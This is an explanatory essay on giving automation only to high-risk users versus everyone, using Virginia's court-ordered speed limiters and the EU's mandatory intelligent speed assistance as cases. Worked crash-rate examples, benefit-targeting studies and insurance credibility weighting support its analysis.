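# Automating by user risk instead of automating for everyone

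## What does it mean to automate by risk?

Automating by risk means giving a task to a machine only when the person who would otherwise do it is likely to do it badly, and leaving everyone else in charge. The more familiar choice is between automating for everyone and for no one. Virginia and the European Union have recently taken different approaches to the same kind of device, a speed limiter for cars.

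Since July 1, 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order a driver convicted of reckless driving to install a device that tracks the car by satellite, looks up the local speed limit and keeps the car from going faster, as Boleman (2026) reported in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*. Such devices are called intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, the offender must install one in every vehicle he or she owns, and tampering with it is a crime. The European Union has instead required ISA in every new car sold since July 2024, whoever buys it, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that the driver be able to switch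 ISA off, and bans any version that stops the driver from exceeding the limit.

So the two policies differ in both who gets automation and how much control it takes. These are separate decisions, and someone comparing the results could easily attribute the effects of one to the other.

*Selective automation* gives a machine control for some people or cases and leaves humans in control for the rest. *Uniform automation* gives the machine control for every person and case. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew a similar distinction in public health in the 1980s. A population approach, such as tobacco control, tries to shift everyone's exposure a little, while a high-risk approach finds the people most likely to fall ill and treats them. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reviews this distinction and argues that both approaches leave out how much each person would gain from the treatment.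 Likewise, neither automating for everyone nor automating by risk accounts for how much each person would gain from automation.

### The benefit from automation

*User risk* is the expected harm per mile, flight or decision when a given person is in control. *Machine risk* is the expected harm when the machine controls the same task under the same conditions. The *benefit from automation* is user risk minus machine risk, so it is positive when the machine is safer.

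Some invented figures show why the last quantity is the one that matters. Suppose one driver crashes six times per million miles and another twice, while a machine on the same roads crashes three times. Automating prevents three crashes per million miles for the first driver and adds one for the second. Now suppose the first driver lives in a mountain town where snow interferes with the machine's sensors, so it crashes eight times per million miles. Automating would then add two crashes per million miles, even though the driver is as dangerous as before.

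The question has become practical because AI systems match or beat the average person at more and more tasks, while the people doing those tasks differ widely in skill. For example, national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers as well as sober ones. A machine that crashes at the average rate therefore drives more safely than drunk drivers but less safely than sober ones, so a single decision about whether to automate for everyone will be wrong for some people.

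Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) formalize the choice between risk and benefit in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which covers courts, hospitals and welfare offices that use predictions to decide who gets an intervention. Y(0) is what happens to a person without the intervention, and Y(1) is what happens with it. One rule intervenes when the expected value of Y(0), given what the institution knows about the person, passes a threshold. The other intervenes when the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0) passes a threshold. Only the second rule gives the best average outcome. Even if the budget covers just a tenth of the population, the best policy ranks people by the difference and treats the top tenth. If Y is harm and the intervention is automation, then Y(0) gives user risk, Y(1) gives machine risk, and the drop from user risk to machine risk is the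 benefit.

The difference between targeting by risk and targeting by estimated benefit varies by field. Inoue describes a re-analysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease among those treated by an estimated 1.65 percentage points, while treating the people whom a statistical model expected to benefit lowered it by 9.36 points. Both figures come from a model fitted to the trial data afterwards, not from a trial comparing the two rules. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) plotted benefit against baseline risk in five datasets and found that the relationship differed between domains. For a planner who cares only about the total gain, ranking people by estimated benefit did at least as well as ranking them by risk in all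 five, even when the estimates were fairly badly biased. The advantage shrank when the planner gave extra weight to those at highest risk. Giving those people priority is a respectable reason to target risk, but it is a moral preference that an institution ought to state openly.

Real policies also go by user risk for a simpler reason, which is that risk is easier to observe than the benefit of automation. Convictions and crash records already exist. Measuring the benefit means comparing how the same trip would go by hand and by machine, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Analysts fill the gap by comparing similar people, but as Liu and colleagues explain, this requires that people of every type had some chance of being in either group. A programme that gives speed limiters only to convicted speeders therefore produces no evidence about what a limiter does for anyone else.

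User risk is a fair proxy for the benefit of automation when machine risk is roughly the same for everyone. Whether machine risk is that uniform depends a lot on how much of the task the machine takes over.

### Three meanings of "high risk"

So far, "high risk" has described a person who errs often, but much of the literature on AI uses the term for something else.

*Case risk* is the chance that a given case (a scan, a defendant, a trip) ends badly, whoever handles it. For example, American courts use tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. The score doesn't measure how well the judge decides. A judge with poor judgment has a high user risk even when the defendants are harmless, and an excellent oncologist may have a low user risk even when most of their patients will die.

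Risk can also mean the stakes, or how much harm an error would do. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) uses this definition and treats a task as low-risk when its mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

A formula helps to keep these apart. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) breaks the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors:

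expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The formula was designed for machines, but it applies equally well to a human operator. The first factor is high if the operator makes frequent errors, the middle one depends on whether anybody catches the failure before it takes effect, and the last is high when the stakes are high. The formula has no separate factor for case risk, since a patient can die without anyone having failed.

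These meanings of risk can lead to opposite recommendations. A driver's poor record is a reason to automate the driving, but many frameworks for overseeing AI keep a human in charge when the stakes are high. Afroogh and colleagues would give AI full autonomy over simple, low-risk tasks and have humans lead complex, high-risk ones, with AI as a critic. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) would similarly have a human monitor the AI when the risk is low and take part in the decision when it is medium or high. European law takes a similar approach. Someone who habitually drives at 100 miles an hour is high-risk in both senses, because they are prone to error at a task where errors can kill. Their driving is a reason to take control away from them, while the stakes are a reason to keep a human in control of the car.

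The arithmetic alone does not support the second conclusion. If an error does the same harm whoever makes it, the benefit of automation is the human's rate of harmful errors minus the machine's, multiplied by the harm per error. Increasing that harm makes a positive benefit larger and a negative one worse, but cannot change its sign. High stakes are therefore a reason to find out whether the human or the machine makes harmful errors less often, but concluding that a human should be in charge requires a further premise.

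There are several reasons to keep a human involved. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a human may be worth having even where AI does better on average, because people can catch rare errors with very serious consequences. In the formula, the machine would then fail less often but more severely, which, if true, can make the human the less risky choice. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) gathers other reasons from research on human factors. People who are no longer engaged in a task make mistakes when they must suddenly take over from a failed system, and high levels of automation make them complacent, so they miss its errors. These are good reasons to avoid a system that still relies on a human to catch its errors or take over when it fails, but much weaker reasons to avoid a machine that doesn't need this help. The paper adds that people should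 have control over decisions for which others hold them responsible. This concern about accountability would apply even if the machine made fewer errors.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Afroogh and colleagues themselves report, counts against all this. When the human was better than the AI alone, the two together beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Keeping a human in a high-stakes decision thus tends to lower performance when the AI is better. But the experiments compared overall performance, so they barely affect the argument from rare disasters.

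Case risk is easy to confuse with stakes. Afroogh and colleagues describe tasks of intermediate risk as those with moderate consequences, then cite Dai and Singh's finding that AI is sometimes best avoided for intermediate-risk patients. But in that finding, the intermediate-risk patients are those whose condition is most uncertain. A patient with an even chance of cancer is at intermediate risk, even though a wrong answer could be fatal. The finding is about case risk, so it doesn't support a rule about stakes.

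Frameworks of this kind also sort tasks rather than the people who do them. *When Not to Automate* (2026) has organisations label each task as one to automate, augment, share or preserve for humans. It also warns about processes in which machines do at least 80% of the work by time and no regulator requires a human at any remaining step, because manual fallbacks deteriorate when nobody uses them. That worry is sensible, but the framework gives the same answer for every employee who does a given task, however well they do it.

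### How much control the machine takes

The mildest machines only *advise*. Most versions of the European speed device do this by sounding a warning, vibrating, or pushing the accelerator pedal gently back against the driver's foot. A fourth version slows the car a little, but the driver can override it by pressing harder on the pedal.

A machine that *limits* leaves the person in charge but removes some options, as the Virginia device does. One that *takes over in an emergency* acts only when something is about to go wrong. Since July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), though the driver must be able to override these too. Finally, a machine can *replace* the person altogether.

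Engineers more often use the scale from the standards body SAE, which *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises. It runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. In *partial automation*, which lies between them, a system does part of the task while a human must supervise it. The scale measures how much of the driving the machine does, not how much choice it takes away from the driver. A speed limiter, for example, does almost none of the driving but stops the driver from exceeding a set speed.

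The degree of control matters for selective automation because it determines whether the riskiest people gain the most. A car that drives itself for the whole trip drives just as well with a reckless passenger as with a careful one. Partial automation leaves some of the person's failings in place; a speed limiter, for example, doesn't prevent drunk or inattentive driving. Virginia's programme addresses this by matching the device to the offence. Michael Cassidy, a retired judge whom Boleman quotes, praises it as technology aimed at "the specific dangerous act".

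Automating by risk is harder when a car drives itself but sometimes hands back control. *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* compared drivers with high and low crash risk as they took over from such a car, and found that the high-risk drivers perceived hazards less well. Although this finding is about perception rather than crashes, it suggests that the drivers with the most to gain from automation may be the least fit to take over from it.

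### How people come under the machine's control

A court or regulator can assign the machine *by order*. The Royal Examiner reports that Virginia courts must issue such an order for reckless driving above 100 miles an hour unless they suspend the licence entirely. An order can reach people who would never volunteer, but it requires evidence that a court will accept, so it usually comes after harm or a near miss.

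Assignment *by price* lets the driver decide but changes the incentives. For example, an insurer might charge less to someone who accepts the device. The incentive can also be a faster trip. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Still Depends on the Driver*, Dewees proposes reserving motorway lanes for vehicles with a given level of automation switched on, so that drivers who use it travel faster. Dewees's reason is that some drivers would otherwise turn the features off.

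The weakness of assignment *by choice* is that the people who switch off a speed warning are likely to include many who want to speed, so a voluntary scheme can end up covering mainly careful drivers. European rules try to limit this by requiring the device to come back on every time the car starts. Choice can also be combined with compulsion, as in Virginia, where a defendant may install a limiter before trial and the court may take that into account. The defence attorney Manoli Loupassi told Boleman that he would encourage many of his fast-driving clients to do so.

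The machine can also step in moment by moment. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the basic idea of this approach, called adaptive automation, as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy. User risk then changes over time, so a good operator who has too much to do may be risky for only the next ten minutes. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Such a system can help people whom no court or insurer would have identified as risky. However, control changes hands far more often, and the person has to be ready each time the machine gives it back.

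## When does selective automation do better than automating everyone?

Selective automation does better than automating everyone when some people are safer than the machine and whoever assigns control can identify them accurately enough. The accuracy required depends on how good the machine is.

### The allocation rule

Call a person's user risk *h* and machine risk *a*. To minimise harm, a planner should automate a person when *h* is greater than *a*, and otherwise leave them in control. Each person then accounts for whichever of the two harms is smaller, so

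harm under the rule = average of min(*h*, *a*)

Automating everyone causes harm *a* per person, and automating no one causes the average of *h*. Selective automation causes min(*h*, *a*) for each person, which is never more than *h* or *a*, so it can't do worse than either policy. It does better than automating everyone only when some people are safer than the machine, because it avoids a harm of *a* − *h* for each of them. This assumes that the planner knows *h* and *a* and can assign control freely.

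In an invented population of 100 drivers who all drive the same distance, 80 crash once per million miles, 15 crash four times and 5 crash twenty times. The average is 2.4 crashes per million miles, and the worst 20 drivers account for two-thirds of the crashes.

Suppose the machine crashes twice per million miles. It is safer than the average driver, so automating everyone lowers the crash rate from 2.4 to 2.0. But it is twice as dangerous as each of the 80 safe drivers, so automating only the other 20 lowers the rate further, to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

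Now suppose the machine improves to 0.5 crashes per million miles. Automating everyone gives a crash rate of 0.5, while automating only the riskiest 20 people gives 0.9, because the other 80 still drive themselves at twice the machine's risk. The two policies tie when the machine crashes once per million miles, as often as the safe drivers. For automating everyone to do as well as selective automation, the machine must therefore be at least as safe as the people who would otherwise keep control, not just safer than the average driver. A law with a fixed list of people whose driving is automated can therefore go out of date as machines improve.

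By the same arithmetic, even a rather bad machine can be useful. One that crashes six times per million miles is two and a half times as dangerous as the average driver, but giving it to only the 5 worst drivers would still cut the overall rate from 2.4 to 1.7 crashes per million miles.

### When the test makes mistakes

Convictions and crash records predict risk imperfectly, so any real programme will misclassify some people. Suppose a test flags 20 of the 100 drivers: 9 of the 15 who crash four times, 3 of the 5 who crash twenty times and, wrongly, 8 of the 80 safe ones. That leaves 72 safe drivers in control, along with 6 who crash four times and 2 who crash twenty times. If everyone drives a million miles, these 80 people crash 136 times. Averaged over all 100 drivers,

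harm with the test = 1.36 + 0.2*a*

Uniform automation causes harm *a*, so it now wins once the machine is below 1.7.

| Machine's crashes per million miles | Automate no one | Automate everyone | Automate the riskiest 20, perfect test | Automate 20, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.46 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.14 | 1.70 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.76 |
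| 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.96 |

The figure of 1.7 is the average risk of the 80 people whom the test leaves in control. In general, selective automation beats uniform automation when the machine is more dangerous than the average unflagged person, and beats automating no one when the machine is safer than the average flagged person (5.2 in this example). A better test widens the gap between those two averages. If the planner picked 20 people at random, both averages would be about 2.4, and selective automation would never be the best of the three policies.

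When the machine crashes 1.5 times per million miles, it is still more dangerous than most drivers, but automating everyone now does better than using the test. If each person drives a million miles, automating everyone causes 36 more crashes than using the test among the 72 safe drivers who would have kept control, but prevents 52 among the 8 dangerous drivers whom the test missed.

Missing one of the worst drivers does far more harm than wrongly automating a safe one. If the machine has 2 crashes per million miles, missing one of the worst drivers adds 18 crashes per million miles, while wrongly automating a safe driver adds one. Catching one more of the worst drivers would therefore be worth up to 18 false alarms, so a planner who wants only to reduce crashes should set the threshold for flagging people quite low.

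Treating the test's results as error-free is also a mistake. A planner who assumed that all unflagged drivers crash once per million miles would stick with selective automation until the machine also reached one crash per million miles, long after uniform automation had become better. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) describes the same error in antipoverty programmes, which predict what households consume and then hand out money as though the predictions were exact. In the paper's simulations, two prediction methods were about equally accurate but produced very different allocations. So a planner has to evaluate the test together with the rule that uses it.

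Machine risk is often uncertain as well, especially for a new system. A cautious planner can deal with this by picking the option with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) defines as the welfare lost compared with the policy that someone who knew everything would choose. Suppose the machine in the example might crash anywhere from 0.5 to 3 times per million miles. The worst-case regret, in crashes per million miles, is then 1.6 for automating everyone, 1.9 for automating no one, and 0.96 for using the imperfect test, so the planner would automate selectively. But if trials rule out crash rates above 2, the worst-case regret of automating everyone falls to 0.8, and the planner would choose that instead. The choice can change like this because it depends on the extremes, and Opocher notes that critics object that the method's worst cases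 are sometimes implausible.

### Targeting risk or targeting benefit

User risk stops being a good proxy for benefit when the machine works better for some people than for others. Suppose one driver crashes four times per million miles because of speeding, and another crashes twenty times because of drinking. If a speed limiter prevents half of the first driver's crashes but only a twentieth of the second's, it prevents two crashes per million miles for the speeder and one for the drinker. If there is only one limiter, the speeder should get it, even though the drinker crashes five times as often.

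The best field evidence on this comes from outside driving. To keep customers, companies usually send offers to those most likely to leave. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argued that they should instead target the customers whom the offer is most likely to sway. A phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit, and a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal message. Both used randomised tests, so Ascarza could estimate how much the offer changed the behaviour of different kinds of customers. Targeting by responsiveness cut the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting by risk, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award*. Targeting the riskiest customers sometimes drove more of them away. As Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s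 “Retention Futility”*, these comparisons are simulations based on the field data, and no company ran the two rules side by side.

Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes a related randomised study in which an intervention backfired. When a South American phone company contacted customers to suggest a plan that suited them better, the share who left rose from 6% to 10%. Ascarza attributes this to the call alerting some people to how much they were spending. Customers with erratic or declining use were especially likely to leave.

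*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied text and email reminders to renew applications for financial aid. In two randomised trials with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The paper then used the 2017 data to estimate the effect of reminding only half the students. Reminding the half with the highest predicted benefit would have achieved about 68% of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third, which is worse than choosing at random. The reminders seem to have worked best on students who were already close to applying.

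The most successful rule in that study combined the two approaches. It predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder, then used the trial to estimate how the reminder's effect varied with that likelihood. The rule put students with intermediate chances of applying first and achieved about 75% of the full gain. It did better than a more flexible model of benefit because risk is easier to predict than individual benefit, which is hard to estimate even with data on tens of thousands of students.

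The largest differences come from medicine, in the re-analysis of blood pressure treatment that Inoue reviews. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) pooled 10,672 participants from two trials that had randomly assigned people a target systolic pressure of either below 120 or below 140. A model trained on these data estimated that about a fifth of the people with a pressure of 130 or more gained nothing from the lower target, while many people below 130 did gain. That is why treating by estimated benefit had more than five times the average effect of the conventional high-risk approach. This is the effect per person treated, so it doesn't show how much more disease the rule would prevent in total, which also depends on how many people each rule treats. Inoue and colleagues also say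 that the high-benefit approach still needs validation.

These successes do not show that any institution with some data can target benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, the large advantage for benefit targeting came from a simulation that gave the model partial information about people's outcomes in advance. With only the data the five trials had collected, benefit targeting clearly beat risk targeting in just one, an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee. In the other four, the difference was too small or too noisy to show which was better.

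Speed warnings, like offers and reminders, work only if people respond to them, and the drivers who most need a warning may well be the ones who ignore it. Full automation doesn't need a response, so user risk should be a much better guide to its benefit than it was for student aid.

AI assistants for professionals resemble the warning more than the self-driving car. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring et al., 2024) compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Error was the gap between the radiologist's estimated probability of disease and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the radiologist, AI reduced the average error by as much as 1.4 points or increased it by as much as 1.3. Neither years of experience nor the size of a radiologist's unaided errors reliably predicted who would benefit.

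When Yu and colleagues measured unaided error and improvement on the same X-rays, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. When they used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent gain was regression to the mean, because some radiologists had done badly by chance and would have done better on the next batch anyway. Drivers whom a court selects after a bad year will also tend to do better the following year, even without a device, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the device's effect.

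Other radiology research does find that weaker readers gain more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reviews 13 studies with data on individual readers. In several of them, less experienced readers benefited more, although many of the studies had only one reader in a given group. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found that trainees and other non-specialists generally gained the most. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain these results, because the comparisons grouped readers by experience and not by past errors. The relationship between risk and benefit probably varies with the task and the tool, so it has to be measured each time. The most informative trial would randomly assign the tool to people at every level of risk.

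### Costs of the machine, of sorting and of lost control

The allocation rule so far counts only crashes. If the machine also costs money, a planner should automate a person only when the benefit exceeds that cost. Suppose the machine in the example crashes 0.5 times per million miles but costs as much over that distance as one crash. Automating everyone then costs the equivalent of 1.5 crashes per million miles, while automating only the riskiest 20 costs 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1. So selective automation can be the better policy even when the machine is safer than every driver. With the imperfect test, though, selective automation costs 1.66, which is again worse than automating everyone. Arguments for automating everyone tend to assume that the machine adds little or no cost. For example, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues against ordinary driving on the condition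 that autonomous cars cost about as much as other cars.

If the machine has 2 crashes per million miles, selecting users with the imperfect test prevents 0.24 crashes per million miles compared with automating everyone, before counting other costs. Automating everyone is better if testing, appeals and enforcement cost more than preventing those crashes is worth.

Research on social services has examined whether predicting individual risk is worthwhile. Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares two ways to improve a programme, treating more people and better predicting who needs treatment. The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. As *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) explains, a ratio above 2 means that the extra capacity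 does at least twice as much good. In Perdomo's model, the ratio can be above 1 even when the predictions are poor, which suggests that many programmes should treat more people rather than improve their predictions.

But Perdomo limits this conclusion to interventions that are clearly beneficial, and automation often isn't. If a safe driver crashes once per million miles, switching them to a machine that crashes twice per million miles doubles their risk. Automating for more people is a good substitute for better prediction only once the machine is safer than the average person who would be added.

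The field evidence on individual prediction is mixed. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites one study in which Wisconsin schools could get much of the value of an early warning system without predicting each pupil's risk, and another in which individually targeted help against eviction did far better than targeting whole neighbourhoods. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In an earlier model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, untargeted allocation did better in most circumstances, but the model left out the cost of outreach in untargeted programmes. With that cost included, targeting individuals reaches many more at-risk households when those households are scattered across neighbourhoods. If dangerous drivers are similarly scattered among safe ones, the same reasoning favours predicting each driver's risk.

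Where dangerous people are concentrated in an easily recognised group, such as newly licensed drivers, a planner could automate for everyone in the group without scoring each person. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, point out that critics of individual targeting recommend such group-level rules both because they sometimes work at least as well and because they intrude less on people's lives.

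*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that the harm from waiting for a better test can outweigh the benefit of greater accuracy, particularly when need is very unequal. The invented drivers have very unequal risks. If the machine has 2 crashes per million miles, leaving the 5 worst drivers in control for a million miles each causes 90 extra crashes in total. A planner should therefore probably automate driving for the obviously high-risk drivers while still working on the test.

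Automation also takes away people's control, and they differ widely in how much they mind losing it. A planner can treat this loss like the price of the machine and automate someone only if the safety benefit outweighs it. This strengthens the case for leaving safe drivers alone, since they have the least safety to gain. Some committed defenders of human driving also accept restrictions on unsafe drivers. The Drive's *We Need An NRA-Type Lobby for Human Driving*, an opinion piece that urges enthusiasts to become as safe as self-driving cars, agrees that "only the incompetent" should lose their licences.

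Finally, a planner often can't decide who uses automation, because people can decline to use it. *DEV* (2025), a proposal for cars that adjust their level of automation to the driver and the road, notes that some drivers never switch on the automation they already have. Suppose every car in the example has a machine that crashes 0.5 times per million miles, but the 5 worst drivers never use it. The overall rate is then 1.475 instead of 0.5. If the riskiest 20 drivers had to use the machine and everyone else drove themselves, the rate would be 0.9. Requiring automation for a few drivers can therefore prevent more crashes than offering it to everyone, even when the machine is safer than every driver.

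### Mixed traffic

All these calculations treat each driver's risk as independent of who else is on the road. Liu and colleagues list this as a standard assumption when estimating an intervention's effect: one person's treatment must not change another's outcome. The assumption fails in traffic, because one driver's mistake can injure someone else and cars respond to each other.

Interactions between cars can favour either policy. Suppose the machine crashes twice per million miles among human drivers but only 1.1 times when every car is automated, because other machines are easier to predict. Automating everyone then gives a rate of 1.1, which is better than the 1.2 from automating only the riskiest 20 drivers. But the remaining human drivers also benefit when the most dangerous people stop driving. If their crash rate falls from 1 to 0.8, selective automation gives 1.04 and is better again.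 These numbers are invented too, and a trial that automates a few cars on ordinary roads can't provide the real ones, because it doesn't include traffic in which most cars are automated.

People may also drive differently around machines, and manufacturers may design their cars with human behaviour in mind. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models this as a game in which human drivers and a manufacturer each choose how much care to take. The manufacturer chose almost the same level of care when the human drivers differed from one another. This gives mild support to reasoning from the average driver, but the simulated drivers varied only modestly around a common value. The result is weak evidence about roads where a few people are many times as dangerous as the rest, which is where selective automation has the most to offer.

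## How well can risky people be identified in advance?

Insurers and researchers can identify groups of drivers whose average crash risk is several times that of other groups. But most drivers who later crash come from the groups that looked safe, because crashes are rare and depend partly on luck.

### How insurers estimate a driver's risk

Risk stratification usually begins with *rating factors*, which are customer characteristics that correlate with claims. Car insurers commonly use age, gender, vehicle use and past claims, according to *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023). Insurers group customers by these factors and price each group by its average losses. Young drivers, for example, pay more because they are riskier as a group. *Development of a framework for risky driving scenario identification* (2025), which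 followed 100 British and Belgian drivers for 18 weeks, found significantly higher risk at ages 19 to 30 than at ages 46 to 79.

Age and gender can't distinguish a 20-year-old man who never speeds from one who races, as Mao, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information*. So insurers also look at each person's own record, and have to decide how much weight to give it.

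A short record is weak evidence of how risky someone is. *Chapter 11 Credibility*, from an actuarial textbook, gives an example in which good drivers average 0.05 claims a year, bad drivers average 0.15, and the insurer can't tell them apart in advance. If half the customers are of each type, a year without a claim raises the chance that someone is a good driver from 50% to only 52.5%. A year with one claim lowers it from 50% to 27%.

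*Credibility weighting* deals with this by blending the person's record with the group average:

expected crash rate = Z × own past rate + (1 − Z) × group average

The weight Z is close to 1 when a person's losses are stable from year to year and close to 0 when they vary widely (OpenActTexts, *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*). The actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the best weight in 1967. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) gives it as Z = *w*/(*w* + κ), where *w* is the amount of information in the person's record, such as the number of years. The constant κ is large when luck explains most of the variation between records, and small when people really differ a lot.

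Here is the standard example, with invented figures. Drivers average 0.05 crashes a year, or one every 20 years. Each driver's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady rate. The rates differ between drivers according to a gamma distribution with shape 1, so most drivers have low rates and a few have very high ones. In this model κ is the shape divided by the average, which is 20 years. Three years of driving therefore get a weight of 3/23, or 13%, and a driver who had *n* crashes in that time has an expected rate of

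(3/23) × (*n*/3) + (20/23) × 0.05 = (1 + *n*)/23 crashes per year

As a Society of Actuaries study note shows, credibility weighting in this case gives exactly the same answer as a full Bayesian calculation.

| Crashes in the past three years | Share of drivers | Expected crashes next year, per driver | Share of next year's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 0.043 | 75.6% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 0.087 | 19.7% |
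| 2 or more | 1.7% | 0.137 | 4.7% |

A driver who crashed once in the past three years has twice the expected crash rate of a driver with a clean record. But this driver's predicted rate for next year is only 0.087 crashes, down from 0.33 a year over those three years. This 74% drop is due entirely to regression to the mean and would occur without any intervention.

Estimates of a driver's risk improve only slowly as the driver's record gets longer. In this example it takes 20 years for drivers' own records to count for as much as the group average, and few people drive the same way at 40 as they did at 20. According to *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, a 2026 paper on commercial insurance, the standard formula gives old and recent years equal weight, so it can pull the estimate towards a level of risk that no longer applies.

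### Why most crashes come from low-risk drivers

In the worked example, the 87% of drivers with clean records cause about 76% of next year's crashes, so giving the other 13% a machine that never crashed would prevent only about 24%. This is partly because a driver's record is a poor test of risk. But even if a perfect test identified the 13% of drivers with the highest underlying crash rates, giving them the machine would prevent only about 40% of crashes in this model.

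Geoffrey Rose, who distinguished population from high-risk approaches, likewise argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of disease than a few at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each have a very low risk, but there are so many of them that they have half of the affected babies, while mothers of 40 and over have only 13%. As John explains in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Rose saw that reducing many people's small risks often improves overall health more than reducing a few people's large ones.

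For automation, though, the argument works only if the machine is safer than the drivers with clean records. Another reply is that some groups are far riskier than drivers with one recent crash, who in the example have only twice the risk of those with none. This helps less when the group is small. If 5% of drivers are five times as risky as the rest, they cause about 21% of crashes, and they would have to be more than 19 times as risky to cause most of them. A simulation by Habtemichael and de Picado-Santos, which Mao and colleagues cite, found that restraining the riskiest 4% to 12% of drivers would reduce crashes by 9% to 27%. That is a large reduction for a measure that affects only about one in ten drivers, but most crashes would still happen.

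New York's speed cameras identify a more extreme group. NYC DOT (2025), the city's transport department, reported that more than 12,000 drivers got over 20 camera tickets each in 2023, and that these drivers were five times as likely as an ordinary driver to be in a crash that killed or critically injured someone. At that rate, they would be in about as many of these crashes as 60,000 ordinary drivers. Streetsblog NYC's *Data Analysis* (2026), by a road safety campaigner, puts the risk at twice the normal level for vehicles with 16 or more tickets a year and 50 times for those with 30 or more. It gives no source for the second figure, and the jump is so steep that I would be cautious about relying on it.

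Cameras also identify vehicles, not drivers. Cars that pass more cameras get more tickets, so part of the difference may reflect distance driven.

The case for targeting is stronger when harm is measured in deaths instead of crashes, because the most reckless drivers tend to have worse crashes. A pedestrian struck at 30 miles an hour is twice as likely to die as one struck at 25, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2022 Report* (2022). Streetsblog NYC cites a city finding that 28% of fatal crashes in 2020 and 2021 involved unlicensed drivers. In the worked example, the 13% of drivers with a recent crash would cause 39% of deaths instead of 24% if their crashes were twice as deadly as other drivers'.

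Estimating crash frequency and severity together is difficult because a small extra claim is evidence that a driver crashes more often, but also that the driver's crashes are mild. A model that scores both could therefore lower its predicted loss after such a claim. Insurers want a worse record always to mean a higher predicted loss, a requirement that *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (2026) examines.

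### How unequal drivers are in practice

The best measurements come from *naturalistic driving studies*, which put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record months of ordinary driving. They capture near-crashes as well as minor crashes that nobody reports.

Guo and Fang used data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, one of the first studies of its kind. Mao and colleagues cite their paper as finding that 6% of drivers account for 65% of crashes and near-crashes, but the rates Guo and Fang reported suggest a smaller share. The riskiest 6% had 3.95 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles, the next 12% had 1.75, and the other 84% had 0.39. If everyone had driven the same distance, the riskiest 6% would have accounted for about 31% of the events. Their rate per mile was still about ten times that of the safest group.

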